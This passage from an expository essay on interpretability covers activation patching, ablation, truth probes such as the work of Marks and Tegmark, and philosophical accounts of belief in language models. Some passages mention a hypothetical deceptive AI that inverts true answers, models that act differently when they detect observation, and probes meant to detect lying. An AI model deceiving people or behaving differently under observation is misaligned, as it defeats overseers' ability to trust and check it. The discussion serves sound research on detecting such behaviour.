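Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They point out that the same small network can also be described using different directions. In the adapted version, these are the two diagonals of the plane of c and d, (1, 1) and (1, −1). For "dogs", the first diagonal adds 2 to the score, the second subtracts 2, and a adds 2. On this description, the network has a real representation of number along the first diagonal, but the second normally cancels its effect. Patching only the first diagonal changes its contribution to −2, so the total becomes −2 − 2 + 2 = −2.

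Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely in GPT-2. They found a direction with a similar effect even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one is not evidence that the MLP learned anything about names. They also expect such directions in almost every MLP between two components that exchange a signal, and it would be surprising if all of those layers took part.

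Wu and colleagues also object that removing the ineffective part can make a good direction look bad. When they remove it from the direction for *a* in the small network, only 20 per cent of the patch's effect remains if the shortened direction isn't rescaled. Scaling it back to length one restores the full effect, but the same is true for the misleading diagonal. Because the small network has only one output, this check can't separate its good direction from its bad one. The check is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

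Their criticism of the experiments is stronger. By their standard, a patch that switches only 4.2 per cent of answers has failed, so it can't be an example of an illusory success. The other measure, the share of the model's preference that a patch removes, can be large even when the probabilities barely change. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent has removed half of the preference. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually share such a signal, so a consistent shift of nearly half from one of them is significant.

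In a second experiment, patching one direction in an MLP of GPT-2 XL could change its answer about the Eiffel Tower from "Paris" to "Rome", and the effect disappeared when the ineffective part of the direction was removed. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. Such a direction only has to copy an answer from one prompt to another, and it would probably fail on new facts.

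The dispute hasn't resolved how common the problem is, but the small network shows that getting the correct change in output by intervening on a direction doesn't prove that the model uses that direction. Patching the whole component is a useful extra check, but it can't distinguish an inactive pathway from two active pathways that cancel each other out.

### Edits that miss what the model uses

Ablation can also produce a false negative. Suppose c is again a copy of a, and the later layers use whichever of the two is further from zero. Ablating either one alone leaves the probability of "are" at 88 per cent, but ablating both reduces it to 50 per cent. A researcher who tested the entries one at a time would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither.

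Wu and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. A direction in the output of the whole attention step in layer 8 switched the name as predicted in 48 per cent of cases. No direction in any single head of that layer ever switched it, and the two most important heads together switched it in less than 20 per cent of cases. The information was spread across the heads, so testing each one alone missed it.

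Later layers can also compensate for an edit. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated, another changed its output to make up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to develop. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same for individual attention heads in several families of models. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect.

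Rushing and Nanda found that the rescaling step before the model's final prediction can partly offset an ablation. This step divides the activation by roughly its own length. Suppose two heads contribute 2 and 1 along the direction for "are", and the rest of the activation has length 4 at right angles to it. The total length is 5, so the rescaled value for "are" is 3/5, or 0.6. Ablating the larger contribution leaves 1 along that direction but also shortens the activation to 4.12, so the rescaled value is 0.24 instead of the 0.2 it would be if the length were still 5. Rescaling has made up for about a tenth of the loss, even though no other component has changed its output. They also found small sets of neurons that counteract the ablation.

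*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that compensation is always present, and that ablation is too coarse to show this. Its experiments change a signal by measured amounts in either direction instead of deleting it. They cover true-or-false judgements in four models and the task with names in GPT-2 Small. If later components always offset part of any change, ablation will underestimate a component's contribution even when the model has no separate backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes finding any backups by removing the main set of components and looking for others that were unimportant before but now affect the output.

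An edit may also be too small. If the later layers depend only on the sign of a, reducing a from 1 to 0.2 doesn't change the output, even though the model relies on a. Sarfati and colleagues note that weak steering often has a negligible effect on real models, while strong steering can make the output degenerate. Testing a range of strengths is safer than relying on one. Directions learned at the wrong position can also fail, as Hao and Linzen found in BERT's top layers.

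### A map that fits any explanation

To avoid false negatives, a researcher might allow a representation to take any shape within the activation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this freedom makes causal abstraction almost meaningless. They prove that if the map between a network's activations and the causal model's variables can be any reversible function, it can match any network to any algorithm for the same task.

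The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs give different activations in every layer, and that some activation in each layer can produce each possible output. It also assumes that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in order and solves the task.

The invented model of nouns shows how the map itself can supply the right answers. Suppose it translates each activation into two labels, the noun's number and the noun itself. A patch that puts the number of "dog" into "dogs" gives the labels "singular" and "dogs", a combination that no noun produces. The map still has to translate these labels into an activation, and nothing prevents it from using one for which the network outputs "is", such as (−5, 3). If it does this for every pair, all patches will succeed. The map then works as a lookup table, and it could do the same for an algorithm with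 completely different steps.

Sutter and colleagues found that trained maps can do this in practice. They gave Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters the task with names, and tested for an algorithm that first works out the order of the names. With a flexible map, patches had the predicted effect almost every time, even in untrained models with random weights. The map also worked, though less accurately, for the fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task.

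Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which rotate the activation space without bending it. This assumes that the model stores each variable along straight directions. Restricting the map further, to individual entries of the activation, assumes that particular neurons hold each variable. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the success of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but say it doesn't let them formally justify preferring linear maps. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model, so they may have learned part of it.

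The linear restriction would misdescribe a curved representation like the one Sarfati and colleagues found, and it doesn't prevent the subspace illusion, which can occur along a straight line. Testing on new examples gives some further protection. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its success rate was low.

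## Why the prediction is harder to state for beliefs

A researcher needs little more than the rules of English to predict how an edit to grammatical number will change a verb. The effect of an edit to a belief also depends on the model's other beliefs and its goals. Herrmann and Levinstein make this argument in proposing what would make a model's internal state belief-like. They are looking for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely, and whose marks the model combines with other information to select its output.

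### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the beliefs that a probe decodes are mostly true, on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: the decoded beliefs are more or less consistent, or obey the laws of probability if they come in degrees. They stay the same when a sentence is reworded, and the method also works for compounds such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
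- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model tends to use the representation to determine its output, in a role appropriate for belief.

Accuracy is required because true beliefs should help explain why models perform well. A philosopher might prefer to require only reasonable beliefs, since a model trained on misleading text could reasonably believe falsehoods, but reasonableness is much harder to test. Even accuracy can be tested only on settled questions, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by scientists. A probe might have detected one of those properties instead of truth.

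Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model that gives "even" a probability of 0.6 should give "odd" 0.4. However, many properties other than truth are coherent in this way, including being believed by most people in the West. A representation that is uniform across subjects is useful to researchers because they want to read beliefs on questions they can't answer. But a model might represent truth differently for each subject, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them.

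A representation could meet these three criteria and still have no effect on the output, so the criterion of use is also needed. It closely matches Harding's criterion of the same name. The difference, according to Herrmann and Levinstein, is that researchers can usually identify a model's task well enough to test its use of number, but testing its use of a belief takes a "more holistic understanding" of what the model is doing.

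### Umbrellas and record players

Herrmann and Levinstein's example for number was the switch from "are" to "is" after "People". For belief, one of the two prompts they imagine says that it is raining, that you don't want to get wet, and that you can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, because it gives at least some temporary protection, that is evidence that it uses the representation.

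In the other prompt, someone who wants to save money is choosing between two similar record players, at $50 and $75. The model recommends the $50 player because it is cheaper. After an edit that marks "75 is bigger than 50" as false, the model should recommend the $75 player for the same reason.

These predictions seem almost as simple as the one for "People" only because each prompt states a goal. Without the words "you don't want to get wet", the edit to the belief about umbrellas would give no basis for predicting the answer. The predictions also depend on beliefs that the edit is supposed to leave unchanged. The newspaper is the next best choice only if the model still believes that newspapers keep off more rain than apples do.

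Herrmann and Levinstein contrast a system that aims to tell the truth with one that aims to deceive. Both do better at their aims when more of their beliefs are true. Suppose we ask each system whether Paris is in France, then edit its representation of that claim from true to false. The truthful system switches from "yes" to "no", and the deceptive one from "no" to "yes". A researcher who assumed the second system was truthful would see its answer become correct, and might conclude that the edit had corrected a false belief.

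### A calculation with an umbrella

A small calculation shows how a belief and a goal can stand in for each other. Suppose that carrying an umbrella costs an agent 1, that getting wet costs it 5, and that the umbrella always works. If p is the agent's probability of rain, leaving the umbrella behind has an expected cost of 5p. The agent therefore carries it when

5p > 1, that is, when p > 0.2.

The next table shows the choices of this agent, two edited versions of it, and an agent that enjoys getting wet and so has a negative cost for it.

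| Agent | Probability of rain | Cost of getting wet | Expected cost of leaving the umbrella | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | Carries it |
| Original, belief edited | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | Leaves it |
| Original, goal edited | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | Leaves it |
| Enjoys getting wet | 0.8 | −5 | −4 | Leaves it |
| Enjoys getting wet, belief edited | 0.1 | −5 | −0.5 | Leaves it |

Lowering the original agent's belief from 0.8 to 0.1 reverses its choice. The same edit doesn't change the choice of the agent that enjoys getting wet, though that agent uses its belief in the same way, multiplying it by the value it assigns to an outcome. An unchanged choice is therefore not evidence that the agent didn't use the belief.

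A changed choice is ambiguous too. Cutting the penalty for getting wet from 5 to 1 has the same effect on the choice as the edit to the belief, so a researcher who saw only the choice couldn't tell whether the edit had changed what the agent expects or what it cares about. The researcher also couldn't tell which belief had changed. If the agent thinks the umbrella will work with probability q, it carries the umbrella when 5pq > 1. Cutting q from 1 to 0.2 while p stays at 0.8 lowers the left side from 4 to 0.8, so the agent leaves the umbrella at home.

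### Inferring beliefs and desires together

Philosophers and economists faced this problem with people long before it arose with language models. Whether someone takes an umbrella depends only on the probability they assign to rain multiplied by how bad they think getting wet would be. A probability of 0.8 and a badness of 5 give the same product as a probability of 0.4 and a badness of 10, so an observer needs to see more choices to tell the two cases apart.

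Frank Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, showed how to do this with propositions that are "ethically neutral", meaning that the agent doesn't care in itself whether they are true. A coin toss will usually do. Applied to the umbrella, a simplified version of the method has three steps:

1. Ask whether the agent would rather get wet if a coin lands heads or if it lands tails. If it dislikes getting wet but has no preference between these, its probability for heads must be 0.5, however much it dislikes getting wet.
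2. Find the certain cost that the agent considers exactly as bad as getting wet on heads. If this is 2.5, getting wet costs 5.
3. Raise the cost of carrying the umbrella until the agent no longer cares whether it takes it. If this happens at 4, its probability of rain is 4/5, or 0.8.

The method works because the first step determines a belief without any knowledge of the costs. The method also assumes that the agent's goals stay the same from one question to the next.

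Leonard Savage later proved a general result of this type, called a representation theorem. It shows that an agent whose preferences are coherent enough acts as if it had probabilities and utilities (numbers for how good each outcome is) and always chose the act with the highest expected utility. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* points out that the agent need not calculate anything or even have the concept of expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* adds that a different formula might fit the same preferences and match the agent's psychology better, although inference to the best explanation favours beliefs and desires.

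Savage's result also depends on the assumption that an outcome is equally good or bad in every state of the world. If an outcome's value can vary with the weather, two agents with quite different beliefs and values can make all the same choices.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of getting wet | 5 | 8 |
| Cost of carrying the umbrella in rain | 1 | 1.6 |
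| Cost of carrying the umbrella on a dry day | 1 | 0.4 |
| Expected cost of leaving the umbrella | 4 | 4 |
| Expected cost of carrying it | 1 | 1 |

Agent B weights outcomes in the rain 1.6 times as heavily as A does, and outcomes on a dry day 0.4 times as heavily. These weights exactly cancel the difference in their beliefs, for this choice and for any other that depends on the weather. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* discusses rival descriptions like these and argues that they can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent.

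Richard Jeffrey's theory does without Savage's assumption, and it leaves more open as a result. As Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, explain, preferences in Jeffrey's theory generally fix only the products of probability and utility. Their example is an agent called Karla and two hopes, that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, and that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career. Suppose that one description of Karla gives the London hope a probability p of 0.30 and a utility u of 1, and the Copenhagen hope 0.40 and 0.2. Now convert every probability and utility in the description by the rule

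p′ = p(1 + u/2), u′ = u / (1 + u/2).

London now has a probability of 0.45 and a utility of 0.67, and Copenhagen has a probability of 0.44 and a utility of 0.18. The products are still 0.30 and 0.08, and all of Karla's preferences stay the same as long as nothing had a utility of −2 or less in the old description. But she now counts as thinking London more likely than Copenhagen, when before she counted as thinking it less likely. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that theories which rule out such alternative descriptions either require more coherence than any ordinary agent has or rely on information that an observer couldn't get from the physical facts.

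### Interpreting a whole set of attitudes

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis posed the general problem of how to work out what a man called Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean, given every physical fact about him. We can't settle any one of these first, because each helps determine the others, so Lewis proposed constraints on all three together. Under the Principle of Charity, we should represent Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to, allowing for errors that his evidence and training would explain. Under the Rationalization Principle, his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. For example, if his arm goes up, we should attribute beliefs and desires according to which it is good for his arm to go up then.

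Another of Lewis's principles is that what Karl is disposed to say should normally express what he believes, unless we have ascribed to him some special reason for deception or secrecy. Herrmann and Levinstein's deceiving system falls under this exception. An interpreter needs to know about the system's goals before they can infer its beliefs from its answers, but those goals are part of what the interpretation is supposed to discover.

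Donald Davidson argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that an interpreter must work out a speaker's meanings and beliefs at the same time, and he took decision theory as a guide. He later proposed starting from a speaker's preferences about which sentences are true. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find this step puzzling, since someone might choose a sentence either because they believe it or because they want it to be true. A similar question arises when a language model gives a high probability to "It will be sunny tomorrow". The model may have marked the sentence as true, or it may give cheerful sentences higher probabilities.

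Some of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria come from this tradition. Accuracy is close to the Principle of Charity, and coherence reflects the requirement that an agent's beliefs fit together. The machine-learning researcher Bryan Wilder points out that without such standards, we could explain any behaviour by ascribing strange enough beliefs and preferences. For example, if an agent walks into a storm without its umbrella, we could say that it expects sunshine, enjoys getting wet, or believes that umbrellas attract rain.

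### Is grammar really different?

Tests of grammatical number also assume a task, and a model told to write ungrammatical sentences is like the deceiving system. The effect of number depends on other things the model represents too, such as which noun is the subject. In these respects, number and belief differ in degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein say only that the task is usually easy to identify in linguistic cases.

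But the difference in degree is very large. Almost all English text follows the same rule of agreement, so a researcher who assumes that rule will seldom be wrong. No comparable rule links the belief that it will rain to what someone does next, because they might take an umbrella, cancel a picnic, lie or do nothing.

Under Harding's control condition, an edit to one property should leave the others unchanged. This condition is also harder to apply to beliefs than to grammatical number, because beliefs support one another. A coherent agent that lowered its probability of rain would also lower its probability that the streets will be wet. If an edit changes only the belief about rain, the agent's beliefs become incoherent, and it may still carry an umbrella because it expects wet streets. If the edit changes both beliefs, the researcher can't tell which one caused the new choice. So before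 the experiment, the researcher has to decide which related beliefs should change and by how much, a decision that isn't needed when changing "key" to "keys".

### Does belief require an internal state?

On a dispositional account, to believe that it will rain is to be disposed to act, speak and react in suitable ways. On an interpretationist account, a system has whatever beliefs make the best sense of its behaviour. Neither account requires a particular internal state that carries the belief, as Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge. They look inside for practical reasons. Researchers can see and change everything in a model, but Herrmann and Levinstein thought there was little behaviour to use as evidence.

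If one of these accounts is right, a researcher doesn't need an internal test to find out whether a model believes something. An internal test can still show whether a particular direction or set of activations is responsible for the behaviour. Anyone who wants to detect a false statement by reading a model's activations needs to know this, whatever belief turns out to be. Lewis's version of interpretationism also allows such evidence. His physical facts include the states of all Karl's parts and the causal relations between them, which for a language model would include the results of every possible intervention.

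The philosophers Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that internal tests can't tell belief from similar states. One of these is acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it. A climber may plan as if a rope will break while thinking it probably won't. A representation of an accepted claim could be fairly coherent, work across many subjects and influence the output, so it might meet much the same criteria as a belief. But belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede also raise the possibility of fragmented belief, where an agent believes different things in different contexts. They argue that researchers need to observe behaviour in many settings to detect either acceptance or fragmented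 belief.

This is a good objection to tests that use a single kind of prompt. It may not count against internal tests in general, because researchers can vary the context and read the internal state each time. If they make the consequences of getting wet more serious but keep the weather forecast the same, a belief about rain should stay at 0.8, whereas an accepted assumption might change.

Friedman and Duede also report a more radical objection by Cappelen and Dever, who imagine a module that constrains how the brain behaves without being directly involved in its neural circuits. Someone who studied only the firing of neurons would never find this module, even though they would need it to explain how the brain works. A language model has no obvious counterpart to the module, since researchers can record the entire computation. But the record would not by itself explain the computation, and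 researchers might still fail to recognise a pattern spread across many components.

### More behaviour to observe

With people, one way around the problem is to pay them for honest forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a scheme that pays someone who announces a probability x

1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true, and 1 − x² dollars if it is false.

Someone whose real probability is p expects to earn the most by announcing x = p. If p is 0.8, announcing 0.8 earns 84 cents on average, while announcing 1 earns 80. A model can't receive the money, and might not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein add that models don't make long-term plans and only output probabilities for tokens, so they produce too little behaviour for traditional methods to use.

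The second part of this argument is out of date, because models now work as agents that search the web, write and run code, and send emails. Friedman and Duede propose comparing these agents' actions as the prompt, the available tools and the earlier conversation vary. Wilder describes experiments on simpler decisions, where researchers can calculate how a belief should affect an action. If a number summarises all the information a model has about the weather, then among cases where that number is 0.7, the model should take an umbrella equally often whether or not it later rains. If it takes one more often when it later rains, it has information that the number leaves out. Strong models nearly meet such conditions.

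An agent that moves a picnic indoors reveals something about its probability of rain only if we know how much it minds a wet picnic. Observing more of an agent's behaviour makes it easier to infer its beliefs and goals together, but each new kind of action can involve a new goal. Friedman and Duede also mention that a system may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it, which is a reason to keep examining its internal representations.

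Interventions on agents are also harder to interpret because an agent can gather new evidence after the edit. Suppose a researcher lowers an agent's probability of rain to 0.1 and the agent then checks a forecast. The agent may raise the probability back to 0.8 and take the umbrella, even though it used the edited belief when it decided to check. Predicting its behaviour therefore requires an account of how its beliefs should change with new evidence, which Herrmann and Levinstein mostly leave open.

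It may also be unclear whose belief the researcher has edited. Wilder asks whether beliefs belong to the underlying model, to the model with particular instructions, or to the model at a certain point in a conversation. If one model can play both an optimist and a pessimist, it may have a view of its own apart from both roles, or it may only simulate two agents with different views.

### Sceptics and "quasi-belief"

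Some critics think it is a mistake to apply the word "belief" to language models at all. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022) warned that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" make these systems seem more human than they are. He also argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because fundamentally all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means it uses to reach it. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people came to track the truth about many things. A model trained to predict text might do so too.

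The reply is sound, but it establishes only that models could have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that perhaps no representation meets their criteria, and they think that describing models as having beliefs wouldn't be very useful if so. They also set aside other sceptical arguments, such as that a system trained only on text can't refer to anything outside text. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, are similarly cautious about degrees of confidence. They hold that scientists who attribute degrees of confidence to a model should generally be understood literally, and that these attributions are plausible but the evidence for them is inconclusive.

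David Chalmers offers a way to postpone the dispute. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, a talk for the Simons Foundation, he describes the systems we talk to as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-belief that it will rain if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it will rain, whether or not this is real belief. Researchers can then ask what a model will do without first settling what a mind is. Jessica Hullman's satirical dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* shows what can happen when the dispute is not postponed. A speaker trying to present a study of models' decisions responds to objections by replacing "beliefs" with "subjective distributions", then "belief-like representation" and eventually "vectors", and runs out of time before reaching the results. Several readers agreed with the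 audience, since the word "belief" invites people to treat a program as a person.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the standard for quasi-belief is too low. We could say that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned its users' statements into questions, has a quasi-desire to know more about them, yet it doesn't seem to differ from a modern model only in degree. Interventions can help show the difference. ELIZA produced its questions with rules for matching patterns of words, so it had no representation of what it knew about a user that an experimenter could edit to make it stop asking questions. If editing one state in a language model changes its behaviour in many situations, each in the way that a change of belief would predict, the model has something that ELIZA lacked. That state could still fall short of a belief in the full human sense.

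### Separating beliefs from goals

The simplest way to get a definite prediction is to specify the penalties in the task. If the prompt says that carrying an umbrella loses 1 point and getting wet loses 5, cutting the model's probability of rain from 0.8 to 0.1 should change its choice, but cutting it from 0.8 to 0.3 should not. This is a more demanding test than checking whether the choice changes at all. It assumes that the model chooses according to these penalties, and the result applies only to tasks that specify them.

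Researchers can also measure the model's goals. They might tell the model that the chance of rain is 30 per cent, then raise the penalty for carrying the umbrella until the model stops taking it. If it stops at 1.5, it treats getting wet as a penalty of 1.5/0.3, or 5. This uses a known probability to find an unknown penalty, just as Ramsey's method uses a coin, and it assumes that the model accepts the stated chance. If researchers can find a representation of the penalty for getting wet inside the model, they can also check whether editing the belief accidentally changed that representation.

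Another approach is to test several tasks that depend on the same belief but different goals. Suppose the agent with the umbrella also has a garden. Watering it lowers the agent's utility by 1, and leaving it unwatered lowers utility by 4 if no rain falls, so the agent waters it when 4(1 − p) > 1, that is, when its probability of rain is below 0.75.

| Agent | Umbrella | Garden |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain 0.8, cost of getting wet 5 | Carries it | Doesn't water it |
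| Probability of rain cut to 0.1 | Leaves it | Waters it |
| Cost of getting wet cut to 1 | Leaves it | Doesn't water it |

Adding the garden task distinguishes the two edits, which the umbrella task alone couldn't do. A change of goals could still produce the same choices as the change of belief if it also made the agent care more about its plants. Each further task would require another change of goals, unless a single change made everything in the rain matter an eighth as much and everything on a dry day four and a half times as much. No number of choices can rule out that single change, for the same reason that agents A and B are indistinguishable. A researcher who prefers the simpler explanation, that the edit changed one belief, is assuming that how much an agent minds an outcome doesn't depend on the weather.

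## Truth directions in a true-or-false task

A researcher can avoid much of the difficulty with goals by having the model label statements as true or false. If an edit changes the model's representation of a statement from false to true, the word "TRUE" should become more likely. This prediction is as clear as the one about "is" and "are". Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran this test in *The Geometry of Truth*. Two other teams had already trained probes for truth, and the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann had found that such probes fail on statements containing the word "not".

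### Early probes for truth

Representing truth could help a model trained only to predict text. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, point out that the sentence after "The sun orbits the Earth" might correct the mistake, while the sentence after "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to discuss other planets. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements. The model first memorised individual facts and much later learned to separate true from false, which improved its predictions.

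Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 statements on six topics. They made most of the false ones by swapping in a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained a small neural network on a model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy reached 71 per cent for OPT-6.7b and 83 per cent for Llama 2 7B. When they prompted OPT to label the statements itself, it was right about 54 per cent of the time.

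Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained probes without telling them which statements were true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, answers each question both "Yes" and "No" to make a pair of statements, x⁺ and x⁻, and looks for a probe p that minimises

[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises indecision. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the probe's accuracy did not fall.

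A probe can also reduce this penalty to zero by giving 1 to every "Yes" statement and 0 to every "No" statement. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" statement's activation, and doing the same for the "No" statements.

### The failure on negated statements

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt both kinds of probe for LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters. They tested Azaria and Mitchell's method on statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover three layers.

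| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated, no negations in training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated, negations from the other topic in training | 53–60% | 57–63% |

The probes in the last row did little better than guessing, even though their training data included the original version of every negated statement. The scores below 50 per cent are more informative, because a probe that had learned nothing would be right about half the time. The probes with those scores had learned to detect something that accompanies truth in plain statements and often falsehood in negated ones, such as a close association between "earth" and "sun".

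Contrast-consistent search did no better, with an accuracy of 50 to 57 per cent. In the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for negated ones, so it had learned to detect "not". Subtracting each group's average activation had not prevented this.

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) offers an explanation with two directions. One separates true from false in every statement, and the other reverses when the statement is negated. Call the corresponding shifts g and p, and measure each activation from the average for statements of its kind. A true plain statement is then at g + p, and a true negated one is at g − p. A probe trained on plain statements measures along g + p, so it gives a true negated statement a score of

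(g + p)·(g − p) = ‖g‖² − ‖p‖².

If p is longer than g, the score is negative, and the probe labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true. If p and g are equally long, the probe does no better than chance on negated statements. Training on both affirmative and negated statements cancels p and leaves g.

### Finding the activations to edit

Marks and Tegmark used simpler statements whose truth or falsity the models had very probably learned. Their datasets cover the locations of cities ("The city of Baghdad is in China"), the meanings of Spanish words, and comparisons of numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine. Other datasets contain negations of the city and Spanish statements, or pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or". Marks and Tegmark sampled the countries for the false city statements in proportion to how often each appeared in the true ones, so that a probe couldn't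 succeed by learning that statements ending in "China" are usually false.

They also wanted to separate truth from probability. Among plain statements about Spanish words, truth correlated at 0.95 with the log probability that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 assigned to the text. Among negated ones, the correlation was −0.89, because the model assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Another dataset, "likely", contains 10,000 passages that state no particular fact and end in either the most likely or the hundredth most likely next token.

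To find where Llama 2 might represent truth, they gave it two labelled statements about cities followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then patched in activations, one position and layer at a time, from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". In the 13-billion-parameter model, patches made "TRUE" more likely in three places:

- at the city's name, where the patch probably just replaces Chicago with Toronto
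- at the last word of the statement and its full stop
- at the end of the prompt, where the model's final step converts the activations directly into words such as "True"

Marks and Tegmark guessed that the activations at the end of the statement hold its truth value, because at that point the model has processed the whole claim but not the request for a label. The patches alone can't confirm this, since an activation from the "Toronto" run may also carry the name of the city.

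### Editing along the difference in means

To isolate truth, they ran the statements without any labelled examples, collected the activations at the full stop, and computed

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the average activation for true statements and μ⁻ the average for false ones. They compared this difference in means with directions from logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe, and from contrast-consistent search. They scaled each direction so that adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one, as measured by its own probe.

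The test prompts contained two labelled statements about Spanish words and a third for the model to label. Marks and Tegmark added θ at the end of false statements and subtracted it at the end of true ones. The normalised effect of an edit is a ratio like the restored share in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. If D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the effect on false statements is

(D⁻ after the edit − D⁻) / (D⁺ − D⁻),

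where D⁻ is the value for false statements and D⁺ the value for true ones. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. For edits to true statements, D⁺ and D⁻ change places.

| Direction learned from | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
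| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| "Likely" passages | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
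| "Likely" passages | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about cities could therefore reverse the labels of statements about Spanish words almost completely. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for such experiments, reports similar values of 0.88 and 0.98, compared with Marks and Tegmark's 0.85 and 0.97. Marks and Tegmark studied only Llama 2, but *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that similar edits switched the label in almost every case for all the models it tested except Qwen.

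### Why equally accurate probes had different effects

In the 13B model, probes trained on number comparisons labelled more than 95 per cent of the Spanish statements correctly, whichever method Marks and Tegmark used. But edits along the difference-in-means direction from those comparisons had effects of only 0.26 and 0.53, and edits along the logistic regression direction had effects of only 0.07 and 0.13. Training on "larger than" comparisons alone gave less accurate probes but more effective edits.

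This is partly because the best direction for reading a property need not be the direction along which the property varies. Suppose an activation is (t + s, s), where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and s is an unrelated property that averages zero in both groups. The difference in means is (2, 0). Adding it to a false statement's activation changes t from −1 to 1 and leaves s unchanged. Logistic regression instead fits the boundary that best separates the groups. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives exactly t, so the fitted direction is (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) also raises t by 2, but it lowers s by 1, so the edit fails the control condition even though the probe classifies every statement correctly.

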